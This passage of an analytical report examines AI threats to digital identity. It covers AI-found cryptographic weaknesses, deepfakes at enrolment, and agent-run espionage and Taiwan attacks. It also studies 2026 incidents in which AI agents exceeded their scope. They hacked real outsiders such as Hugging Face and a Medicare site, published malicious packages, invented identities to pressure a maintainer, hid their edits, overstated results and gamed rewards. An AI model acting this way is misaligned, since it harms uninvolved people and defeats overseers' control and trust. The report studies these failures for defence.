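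Signatures made before the crisis could still be trusted because Estonia requires an independent time-stamp on every legally binding signature. A contract stamped in 2016 must have existed in 2016, before anyone knew how to forge the signature. This protection works only if the time-stamping service's key is sound. If a new discovery weakened the method that cards and time-stamps both use, an attacker could forge the date as well as the signature. Archives would need new stamps made with a stronger method before such forgery became possible.

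### Two AI findings of autumn 2026

People found the Estonian flaw by studying public keys for patterns, which AI can now do. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working with cryptographers, had found two weaknesses in RSA with 1,024-bit keys. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that one makes it easier to forge signatures and the other makes it easier to factor keys into their two primes.

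Neither is a practical way to impersonate ordinary citizens. A forgery takes about four billion queries, according to *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026). If each query is a request to the device that holds the key, a forgery would take 127 years on an identity card that answered once a second, but less than five days on a server that answered 10,000 requests a second. Old signing servers are therefore at greater risk than old cards. Operators should already have retired these keys, because NIST stopped approving them for new signatures after 2013.

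Estonia's faulty cards had 2,048-bit keys, and key length greatly affects how hard a key is to break. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) describes how the engineer Stephen Weis used Claude to adapt existing software and factored an 896-bit number in ten days in September 2026, using about 30 years of graphics-chip time. By the standard formula for the best published method, a 1,024-bit key is about 30 times as hard to factor as that number, and a 2,048-bit key about 35 billion times as hard. At $2 an hour per chip, factoring the 1,024-bit key would cost about $16 million. A state might pay that for a key that signs everyone's credentials, but not for one citizen's key.

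The second finding was reassuring. Estonia's renewed cards used a standard elliptic curve called P-384, which Cybernetica says the engineers chose because operating systems and applications supported it best. NIST published this curve and several others in 2000. Their makers derived them from seeds, starting numbers that the NSA supplied without explanation. Some people suspected that the agency had tried many seeds until one produced a curve only it could break. Valsorda explains that P-256 and P-384, two of these curves, secure much of the web, so a backdoor in them would have endangered far more than identity cards.

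Schneier's *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* reported a rumour that the seeds came from English sentences and a $12,000 prize for finding them. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that one of its internal models had worked out where the seeds came from in under half an hour. An ordinary random number generator, started from a computer's clock, had produced them. Valsorda, who had announced the prize, reproduced the result.

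If the seeds came from a routine program, a deliberate search for a weak curve is much less plausible, though still possible. Even a curve that nobody sabotaged could have an unnoticed weakness. Knowing how the seeds were generated does not help an attacker, because the seeds are public and every card has its own secret key.

### The disclosures of December 2026

This possibility became more pressing within weeks, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the mathematics, so they have always existed and no software update can remove them. The companies have not named the affected methods or published how the attacks work.

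*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post by Matthew Prince, who runs Cloudflare and had received a briefing, advising people to assume that "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography" needs replacing. Estonia switched from one of these methods to the other in 2017, and if Prince is right, both are in doubt.

On 2 December, the NSA told operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's standards for these methods. American and British officials nevertheless said there was no immediate threat, and *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. That is compatible with the companies' statement, because a weakness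 can make an attack far easier but still impractical.

A recorded identity card login is worthless later because each login answers a new challenge, whereas spies can record an encrypted message today and read it once they can break the encryption. Countries therefore don't have to protect past logins, but they must replace the cards before an attack becomes practical.

National identity cards may not become quantum-resistant fast enough. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to quantum-resistant cryptography in the first half of 2027. Daily Baltic's *Estonia aims to issue quantum-resistant ID cards by 2030* (2026) reports that the Estonian police expect to be ready to introduce such cards by 2030 and consider the existing ones secure until they expire. In 2017, Estonians could fix vulnerable cards with an update from home because the chips already supported another cryptographic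 method. This time the plan depends on new chips, which manufacturers are still developing. *G+D advances post-quantum identity cards through EU research project* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that G+D was only starting to build quantum-resistant methods into identity chips in September.

The new post-quantum methods could also have flaws. Anthropic used unreleased models to find a theoretical quantum attack on two of the post-quantum standards. According to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026), the attack weakens the mathematics only slightly and poses no practical risk today. But a card that people carry for years should support more than one method, as Estonia's did in 2017.

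These results support the first claim in the chain, that AI can find a weakness, and extend it from software to the mathematics that identity systems rely on. They are not evidence that AI can do this on its own, because experts guided the DeepMind agents and researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI chose what to test. No one has reported using the findings against a real identity system.

### Deceiving the system at enrolment

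Cryptography proves that the same key is in use each time, but whether the key's owner gave their real name depends on the checks made at enrolment. A person enrolling remotely typically photographs an identity document and records a short video of their face. Software then checks whether the document looks genuine, whether the face belongs to a live person and whether it matches the photo on the document. An attacker can hold a fake up to the camera or feed generated video directly into the software.

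NIST's 2025 guidelines limit the errors these checks may make. A face comparison may wrongly match two different people no more than once in 10,000 attempts, while automated document checks may accept up to 10 per cent of false documents. The much stricter limit on face comparison offers little protection against a forger who puts their own photograph, or a generated one, on a false document, because the face presented will match the photograph.

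Error rates that are tolerable against occasional fraud may be too high against automation. If the document check accepts one forgery in ten and the check for a live person accepts one generated video in twenty (an invented figure), an attacker will pass both about once in 200 attempts, assuming the checks fail independently. A person might not try that many times, but an agent that submitted 10,000 applications would get about 50 false identities if nobody noticed the volume.

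*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) tested freely available detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. On a standard measure of performance, the detectors scored 50 per cent lower for video, 48 per cent lower for audio and 45 per cent lower for images than they had on older tests. Commercial detectors did better but did not match human forensic analysts. Detectors trained on older fakes tend to miss newer ones, and attackers can switch to a new generator faster than a government can buy a new detector.

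Ordinary people cannot reliably detect cloned voices either. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid found that listeners mistook a clone for the real person's voice about 80 per cent of the time. They recognised AI-generated speech as such only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A telephone call is therefore a poor way to confirm a doubtful application or reset a lost login.

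Neither study attacked a working enrolment service, which could also examine the device, the connection and the applicant's history. The strongest remote check uses the chip in modern passports and many identity cards, which contains the holder's details and photograph, signed by the issuing state. A generated image of a passport can't reproduce that signature, so the attacker would need a real document and a face that matches the signed photograph. The alternative is to see applicants in person, which is slow and expensive but prevents one agent from applying 10,000 times in a night.

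### Central registers and personal wallets

Once a person has enrolled, a country can confirm their identity in two main ways. Services can check a central register each time, or the person can hold signed credentials and present them. A 2024 European Union regulation takes the second approach and requires member states to offer a digital identity wallet, usually a phone app, by the end of 2026. A wallet can also limit what its owner discloses, for instance by proving that they are over 18 without revealing their name or date of birth.

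| Failure | Central register | Wallet |
|---|---|---|
| The central service goes offline | Services cannot check anyone | Checks continue until credentials expire |
| Someone copies the central records | Everyone's data may leak | Still possible, because issuers keep records too |
| Someone steals the issuer's signing key | The thief can forge the register's answers | The thief can create credentials for anyone |
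| Users' devices share a flaw | Limited effect if the register does the checking | Millions of wallets may fail together |
| A thief takes one person's credential | The operator can block it at once | It may work until it expires or services learn that it is invalid |

The wallet mainly removes the need for a live central service and that service's record of where everyone has logged in. The single failures that matter most in this scenario remain. An issuer's key is as valuable as before, and many separate keys can share one weakness, as 750,000 did in Estonia. Some wallets keep users' keys in the provider's data centre instead of on the phone, which avoids dependence on the phone's chip but gives intruders a central target again.

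An issuer can publish a list of cancelled credentials within minutes, but the list protects only services that check it. As an alternative, the EU's technical framework allows credentials that last no more than 24 hours, which the wallet keeps replacing. The issuer can then end any abuse within a day by refusing to renew the credential. But an attacker who keeps the issuer offline for more than a day locks everyone out.

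Reissuing credentials takes much longer, as Estonia found. The EU regulation requires a state to suspend wallets when a breach makes them unreliable, and to withdraw them if it has not fixed the problem within three months. Estonia took five months from suspension to final cancellation, although it had a working fix before it began. Estonia also has a small population. At the 9,000 renewals a day it managed in the first weeks, a country with 50 million affected users would need 15 years. A larger country would have more capacity, but it would have to renew about 550,000 credentials a day to finish in three months.

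People need another way to identify themselves while they wait. In 2017 some Estonians used mobile-ID, a separate system based on a phone's SIM card, and 26,000 more signed up during the crisis. That brought it to 160,000 users, compared with 520,000 people who used their cards electronically that year. A second system helps only if it doesn't share the first one's weakness. Mobile-ID had moved to elliptic-curve cryptography some years earlier, which kept it working in 2017 but would not protect it against a flaw in elliptic curves.

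## Attack campaigns that people started and AI agents ran

In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude to break into companies and government agencies. The hackers picked the victims and Claude did most of the hacking. Ten months later, AI agents attacked Taiwan's government, apparently with less supervision. These campaigns are relevant only to the mildest version of the seventh claim in the chain, that a system can do all this without human direction. In that version, a person sets the aim and the agents carry it out.

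### The espionage campaign of 2025

The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) confirms only "a handful" of successful intrusions and names no victims. Anthropic spent ten days tracing the operation, closed the accounts it found and notified affected organisations.

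Claude's training should have made it refuse, but the hackers claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences, and their software divided each attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own. The campaign is therefore poor evidence on whether Claude would knowingly help a spy.

Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The company bases this partly on the pace of the requests, which peaked at several operations a second, far faster than a person could have issued them. People chose the targets and decided whether to go from studying a target to attacking it, whether to use stolen credentials to get further into a network, and which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, exploiting it and looking around inside, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In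 another, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, and the person spent five to twenty minutes.

At ten minutes of review for every four hours of AI work, one person could supervise about 25 attacks at once, nearly the whole campaign, so human approval did not keep the operation small. But the 80 to 90 per cent figure measures labour, not how much the outcome depended on the people. Anthropic does not report how often the operators rejected Claude's proposals. If they approved everything, they could have dropped the reviews, but if they often refused, the campaign might have failed without them.

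Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks because the hackers had to verify everything. An agent that builds on a false result wastes the work that follows. If one result in five is wrong and each attack depends on five results, only about a third of attacks will rest entirely on correct results (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

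Software can easily catch some of these errors. An agent can test a stolen password by trying to log in, although each failed login gives the defenders another chance to notice. Judging whether a stolen document is valuable is harder and may need a person who knows the subject.

*The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, from IAPS, which also published the HACCA report, says this appears to be the first publicly known case of AI autonomously carrying out multi-step attacks on well-defended targets. It adds that the operation's impact is unknown and that AI was exploiting existing gaps, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. A target with a default password is not well defended at that point, so the case is better evidence of how much of attackers' work AI can take over than of its ability to beat strong defences.

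### The Taiwan campaign of July 2026

In August 2026, some reports described a campaign as a Chinese-linked AI attack on Taiwan, while others described the same campaign as twelve waves of attacks by AI agents on government bodies, a nuclear regulator and at least seven energy companies. Both descriptions are based on findings by Dream, an Israeli security company that found an online archive of the attackers' working files. Dream would not name the targeted country, but the Financial Times identified it as Taiwan.

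SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) describes twelve waves of attacks and gives the same figures that CNN's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026) reports for Taiwan. Over about four days, the AI agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into 85 accounts and took some 2,500 personnel records. Taipei Times (2026) also reports twelve waves in four days against Taiwan's government. On 13 August, Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that overseas hackers had used AI agents against its agencies in July.

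One detail changed as the story spread. CBINEWS's *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (2026) reports that the attackers broke into the nuclear regulator and the energy companies, but Dream's own post, quoted in CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*, describes them as "scanning them all in parallel" for weaknesses. A scan looks for ways in and may find none, so Dream's wording gives no reason to think the agents entered a power company's network, let alone its control systems.

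The agents got much further inside the government itself. They broke into 85 accounts, and 84 of those also gave them access to other internal systems through single sign-on, which lets a person use one login for many services. The agents never had to give a second proof of identity. This partly supports the fifth claim, that an AI system can reach a system that confirms identities. The agents took advantage of other services accepting logins from the government's login system, but SecureWorld does not report that they took over that system and could issue logins for anyone.

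The attackers' software had predicted a 99 per cent chance that this move would work. SecureWorld treats the 84 successes as confirmation, but they count as only one correct prediction because all 84 depended on the same missing check.

In TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck says the agents "invented nothing new". They got in through familiar mistakes, such as weak passwords and internal services left open to the internet. They looked for unknown flaws only in publicly available sample code, and nothing they found there produced a confirmed exploit on the live systems. For the first claim, the campaign shows that agents can find known kinds of weakness in a real government network, while the evidence that AI can find zero-days comes from elsewhere.

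The link to China is also uncertain. The operators' notes were in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, but this is weak evidence because an AI model can write notes in any script. Dream did not blame a particular group, and Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) notes that the ministry did not disclose where the attacks came from.

### How much the agents decided

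Kenny Huang, who chairs the Taiwan Network Information Center, told CNN that this was believed to be the first disclosed case of a fully automated attack on a government, but Dream called it "near-autonomous". *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026) quotes Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep as saying "There's still a human in there somewhere", and reports that the ministry described a mixture of manual work and attacks assisted by AI agents.

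The disagreement is easier to judge one decision at a time.

| Decision | 2025 campaign | July 2026 campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the first victims | People | People, according to outside experts |
| Starting a break-in | AI, after a person approved | Agents, by Dream's account |
| Using stolen credentials | AI, after a person approved | Agents, by Dream's account |
| Adding new victims | People | Unclear |
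| Choosing which data to take | AI proposed, a person approved | Not reported |

If Dream is right, the main change in ten months was the removal of the approvals. The best evidence is how the agents handled obstacles. When an approach failed, they ran research sessions to find methods suited to the target, then used them in the next wave. They also checked their own findings repeatedly and threw out seven as false. Invented findings had been the main handicap of the 2025 campaign, so this suggests that better checking can remove much of the need for a human reviewer.

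The timing does not show whether a person intervened between waves. Twelve waves in four days is an average of one every eight hours, which leaves plenty of time for someone to read the results and redirect the agents before the next wave. Dream says the attackers designed the system to adapt without human intervention, but a person could still have intervened.

The source of the evidence is another reason for caution. Dream reconstructed the campaign from the attackers' workspace, which included AI agents' reports on their own work. Such reports can be unreliable, as the 2025 campaign showed. Dream declined to share the data with Reuters. The ministry's investigation independently supports the main point, that AI agents took part in a real attack, but it describes a hybrid operation in which people had a larger role than in Dream's account.

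The campaign is good evidence for the fourth claim, that a system can adapt to obstacles, at least when the obstacle is a technique that doesn't work. It would have been a harder test if defenders had changed their systems or tried to remove the agents during the four days, but nobody has reported that they did.

It is unclear whether the people or their software added the nuclear agency and the energy companies to the list, because Dream wrote that "the attacker" expanded the operation. If the agents did, the campaign was also autonomous in the stronger sense, because they were choosing whom to attack. An order to spy on a few government offices could then lead agents to a power company that nobody had mentioned.

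### The American alert of November 2026

Attacks of this type had become common by the end of November 2026. CISA's 30 November alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), reports "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. An agentic offensive framework is software that uses AI agents to automate stages of an attack. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) reports that authorities in Switzerland, Italy and Germany issued similar alerts.

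CISA says that the frameworks let attackers work faster, pursue more victims and try more routes into each, but do not change their methods or the vulnerabilities they exploit. The alert does not say how many infrastructure organisations were among the victims, or whether any agent reached their control systems. A CISA spokesperson also declined to say how many federal agencies were affected, according to *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026).

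Attackers can do a lot of harm by hitting more targets, even if they are no more skilled. Companies that help victims recover told Reuters they had seen 30 to 100 per cent more breaches over the past month than a year earlier. Faster attacks on more targets would produce such a rise, but the figures do not separate AI-run attacks from others, and criminals may have become busier for other reasons.

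Fast attacks give defenders less chance to respond. Greig cites Canadian officials who dealt with cases in which attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access to its cloud systems in less than three hours. SecureWorld places the twelve waves in early July, so the attack was probably over when Taiwan began warning its agencies on 20 July.

These frameworks may soon exploit new vulnerabilities as well as the ones attackers used before. According to Greig, Amazon reported in November that Chinese hackers had used one of the frameworks to find what may have been a zero-day while breaking into several Asian universities. Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra already find zero-days routinely in tests. An attacker who connected a model that capable to such a framework would no longer need the victim to have left a known flaw unpatched.

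### Whether unskilled attackers benefit

The FBI has warned that one of these frameworks lets people with "minimal technical expertise" attack many targets at once. The most careful experiment on how much AI helps people hack found that it helped much less than this warning suggests. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which AISI commissioned from RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted hacking exercises, half of them with access to leading AI models. The researchers measured uplift, the amount by which AI improved people's results.

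The exercises included three complete attacks, from first access to final goal. The trial found no statistically clear evidence that AI helped people finish them, and almost nobody finished the harder ones with or without AI. On the easiest, the completion rate was higher with AI, by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical experience. Novices who succeeded were 2.2 times as fast with AI. All these differences could have been due to chance.

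The trial found no clear uplift, but it could easily have missed a moderate effect. If half the participants were novices, each group had about 39 of them, and chance alone could produce a gap of around 20 points between groups of that size. The trial is stronger evidence against a large effect, particularly for the harder attacks.

The trial also helps to explain the 2025 campaign. In the month the trial began, state hackers were using a model of the same generation to get into real organisations. They had skills that the novices lacked and had built software to coordinate many copies of the model. Dream made the same observation about the Taiwan attack, writing that a working system "takes more work than ‘just’ running a model". The need for that work used to protect potential victims from unskilled attackers, but it protects them much less once somebody has packaged the work in a framework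 that others can use.

Newer models have weakened the trial's result further. The participants carried out the attacks themselves, with help from models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The best models of late 2026 can complete an attack on a simulated company network on their own, so an attacker who gives an agent a goal may not need to understand the individual steps.

Refusals remain an obstacle for novices who rely on commercial models. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40 per cent of those had to ask at least three more times. Novices can largely avoid refusals by using an open-weight model, but it will be weaker.

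Microsoft has found evidence that prominent Chinese state-backed groups use one of the frameworks, according to Greig. A rise in AI-run attacks could therefore come mostly from experts carrying out more attacks, and the published figures do not show how many attackers are new.

### A worm that works out its own attacks

The clearest measurements of adaptation come from laboratory work on a computer worm, a malicious program that copies itself from one machine to the next. Ordinary worms, such as WannaCry in 2017, carry a fixed set of exploits, so they can spread only to machines with the matching flaws, and they stop once enough owners have patched those flaws. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm with no fixed set of exploits, developed mainly at the University of Toronto. It uses an AI model to examine each machine, guess where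 the weakness is and write an attack for it. If the attack fails, the worm revises it or tries another. It can still look for other flaws after an owner patches one.

The researchers released the worm on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, including servers, office computers and small connected devices. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, without helping it. In an average run, the worm found 31.3 weaknesses, took full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62 per cent of the network. In the longest chains, the copies reached a seventh generation.

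The worm's model was released with open weights in 2025 and runs on a single data-centre chip, so it was far behind the best models of 2026. The worm was designed to run this model on captured machines, at the victims' expense. Anthropic could interrupt the 2025 campaign by closing accounts, but no company could stop a worm of this kind that way.

Individual attempts to take over a machine succeeded only 44 per cent of the time. In most failures the worm had chosen a suitable method but made a mistake in the code. Other copies then tried again. About ten of the 33 machines had still not been captured after a week, although five tries per machine would be enough to capture 94 per cent of them if every attempt had the same independent chance (1 − 0.56⁵ ≈ 0.94). Some machines were evidently too difficult for this model, even when more copies tried, but a better model might succeed.

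Guan and colleagues also tested three flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts, using published information that it read during the attack. For two of the three flaws, that information included instructions for an exploit, so the worm only had to adapt a known method to its target. This is still dangerous for anyone who patches slowly, because the worm could start using a new attack as soon as somebody published it.

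### What the worm needed

The network was much easier to attack than a well-run real one. The researchers had planted at least one weakness in every machine, and none of the machines had antivirus software or an active firewall. The worm did not try to hide, because the researchers deliberately left out features that would have helped it do so. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reasonably concludes that the experiment is stronger evidence for adaptation than for covert operation.

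An outbreak grows only if each copy produces more than one new copy on average, so its growth depends heavily on the share of machines that are vulnerable. Suppose each copy can reach 20 fresh machines and spreads to 62 per cent of the vulnerable ones. If all 20 are vulnerable, it makes about 12 new copies. If only one is, it makes an average of 0.62, and the outbreak dies out. An adaptive worm can exploit more kinds of weakness than an ordinary one, so more machines will be vulnerable to it, but the experiment cannot show how many that would be on a typical company network.

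The worm also needed prepared tools to copy itself. The model kept making mistakes when it had to install the software on its own, but with the tools, the worm got a new copy running on 88 per cent of the machines it had taken over. In the main runs, all the copies shared chips that the researchers provided. In a separate test, the worm set up its model on a captured machine with a suitable chip in 22 of 32 attempts. The researchers accept that the worm might spread more slowly if it started with only one such machine.

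The AI worm took a week to reach about 20 computers, while WannaCry reached hundreds of thousands within days. The number of machines the AI worm infected rose at a steady rate at first, although a worm's spread accelerates if every new copy finds new victims. The small network may partly explain the slow spread. Reasoning about each target also takes time, which gives defenders longer to notice the attack.

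None of the 33 machines was an industrial controller. The model needed a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, which a small waterworks is unlikely to own. The worm can infect machines without such a chip, but the copies on those machines have to send their queries to a captured machine that has one. If a plant's firewall blocked that traffic, a copy inside the control network could not reach the model that writes its attacks.

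## Intrusions that no one ordered

The worm and the Taiwan campaign did what people had built them to do. In four sets of incidents in 2026, however, AI agents attacked real outside systems that nobody had asked them to attack. These cases come closest to the strongest sense of autonomy, in which nobody wanted an attack. In three of the sets, people had told the agents to hack only a practice target. In the fourth, the task was to research medical spending.

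### A research task in Australia

OpenAI gave a task to an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. Early on 19 June, it then hacked a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files.

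The known harm was small. The site held aggregate figures on health spending, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). That article dates the breach to 18 July, a month later than the tabled documents do. OpenAI told the government that the agent had read parts of the site's internal program files and written a small test file. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent read personal information, deleted data or kept its access.

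OpenAI found the breach only when it looked back through billions of past runs. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not email the responsible agency until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and staff first saw it the next day. The part of the email that Information Age quotes describes what the agent did but not why.

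### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, the test of writing exploits for known flaws, and intended them to work alone and offline. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, the company that hosts AI models and data. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, wrote it after six days at OpenAI. About 95 per cent of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

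In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator access to part of its systems, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took production credentials and some internal data. One agent forged a login token with Hugging Face's signing material and downloaded a private file from a user's account.

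Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company noticed the intrusion first, through its own AI-assisted detection. It cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the intrusion three days later. It did not yet know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, after an alert about its own systems.

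OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents in another ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. A week later, the agents' heavy traffic knocked an internal service offline. OpenAI fixed the flaw it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July.

OpenAI attributes the attack to a combination of impossible tasks, a model trained to be highly persistent, and messages from other agents that drew each new agent in.

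### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 records of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, and Anthropic later found a fourth, from January. In all four, Anthropic had told the model it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. One of the models was Claude Mythos 5, which came out after Mythos Preview. The details below are from the fuller assessment Anthropic published in September.

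| Model | Assigned target | What it did to outsiders | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | A fictional company | Published a malicious package in a public software library, then used credentials leaked by one of the machines that installed it to enter a security company's database | The library removed the package within an hour; the session later timed out |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A fictional company's chat application | Broke into a real company with almost the same name, downloaded user data and deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
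| Internal research model | Practice machines that shut down midway | Broke into unrelated organisations' machines and cloud accounts | It recognised a real company's name and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | A practice machine that it had accidentally cut off | Took administrator access to an outside system and read one person's details | It ran out of budget |

Fifteen outside machines installed the malicious package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that test new packages in isolation, so this incident did less harm than it could have. The company that Opus 4.7 attacked lost real data.

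No one at Anthropic noticed any of the incidents as they happened. The January incident stayed undiscovered until August because the first search had missed a set of records. Anthropic then searched 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

### The AI Security Institute's incident

Between 25 and 28 July, AISI was comparing seven models on two cyber ranges. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions AISI counted, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

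In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Agents also sent harmful files to real people. One left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents, and later agents found and used those messages.

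AISI has found no real-world harm as a result. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on the morning of 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI says the agents did these things to complete the task they had been set. It also blames its own preparations, because some prompts wrongly led the agents to think the task had no legitimate solution, and none told them to leave outsiders alone.

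Only one of the ten runs involved GPT-5.6 Sol, so the other nine must have been Mythos 5's. That is 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21 per cent), compared with 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3 per cent). Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that wide, but the runs were not fully independent, because some agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports cases beyond these four sets. They involved financial, medical and government data, and OpenAI also disclosed them months late.

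### Did the models think it was all a simulation?

In September, Anthropic withdrew its July explanation that its models had apparently attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of the exercise. The explanation had seemed reasonable because Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the internet around it was simulated. Anthropic said it should not have relied so heavily on what the model said it believed.

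Researchers tested whether the model attacked because of what it believed about the situation. They took the record of an incident up to just before a harmful step, edited the evidence in front of the model, and let it continue many times. If the model attacked because it thought the target wasn't real or that it had permission, evidence to the contrary should have stopped it.

| Model | What the researchers added | How often it still acted against the target |
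|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the machine was real | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the target that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | An operator's note forbidding access | 0% |

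When there were signs that the target was real, the share of runs in which Mythos 5 said it might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it attacked just as often. The model could recognise such evidence. When researchers showed separate copies of it each piece on its own, the copies judged 79 per cent of the evidence to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgement for about 1 per cent of its actions. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it carry on.

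The plain statement stopped Mythos 5 from publishing the package as it had planned, so a false belief partly explains its behaviour. But the model was too ready to hold that belief, and even after the statement it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22 per cent of runs.

A false belief that the target was not real explains almost nothing about Opus 4.7's attack. When questioned during the attack, it identified the target as a real company in 89 per cent of its answers. The Hugging Face agents also recognised that they had left the exercise, since METR found that they identified the attack as out of scope and unethical.

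### Did they think they had permission?

Opus 4.7 said it had authorisation in 75 per cent of answers, reasoning that it could reach the company from the exercise and that the names matched. When researchers asked who had authorised it, it admitted every time that its actions were not permitted. None of Anthropic's four prompts specified which systems the model could attack, and a sentence setting limits would probably have prevented this incident.

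An instruction to stay within scope has less effect over a long job. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 to touch only the systems named in its task, it stopped immediately in 90 per cent of runs if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent if it had taken three more steps since. The runs in these incidents lasted from 10 to 34 hours.

Poor instructions cannot explain the Hugging Face attack. ExploitGym's instructions allowed the agents to use only the specified flaw and stated that they would fail if they used anything else. The agents discussed this rule at length and looked for ways around it. In the Medicare agent's case, a human researcher would not need to be told that a question about health spending does not justify hacking a government website.

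### Recklessness in pursuit of the task

Most of the evidence fits the reading that the models kept trying to finish the task without giving enough weight to the harm. If that is right, trouble should be most common where the models have no legitimate way to finish, and it was. No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those tasks made up 93 per cent of the ones that agents discussed with each other. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one (93/198 ÷ 7/700 ≈ 47).

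Models that can give up should also do less damage. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that it could end a broken task without penalty, the model did so every time, within four steps of finding its target gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's software kept the session going, and the model then broke into somebody else's machine.

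An impossible task raises the risk that an agent will target outsiders, but in some of AISI's runs the agent did so even though it had everything it needed for the intended solution.

Training can teach this behaviour. OpenAI describes an agent that had to give a social media post a particular time, although the page offered no way to set one. The agent took administrator control of its own machine, changed the time and earned a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the model that led the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic looked for a similar cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning but did not find one.

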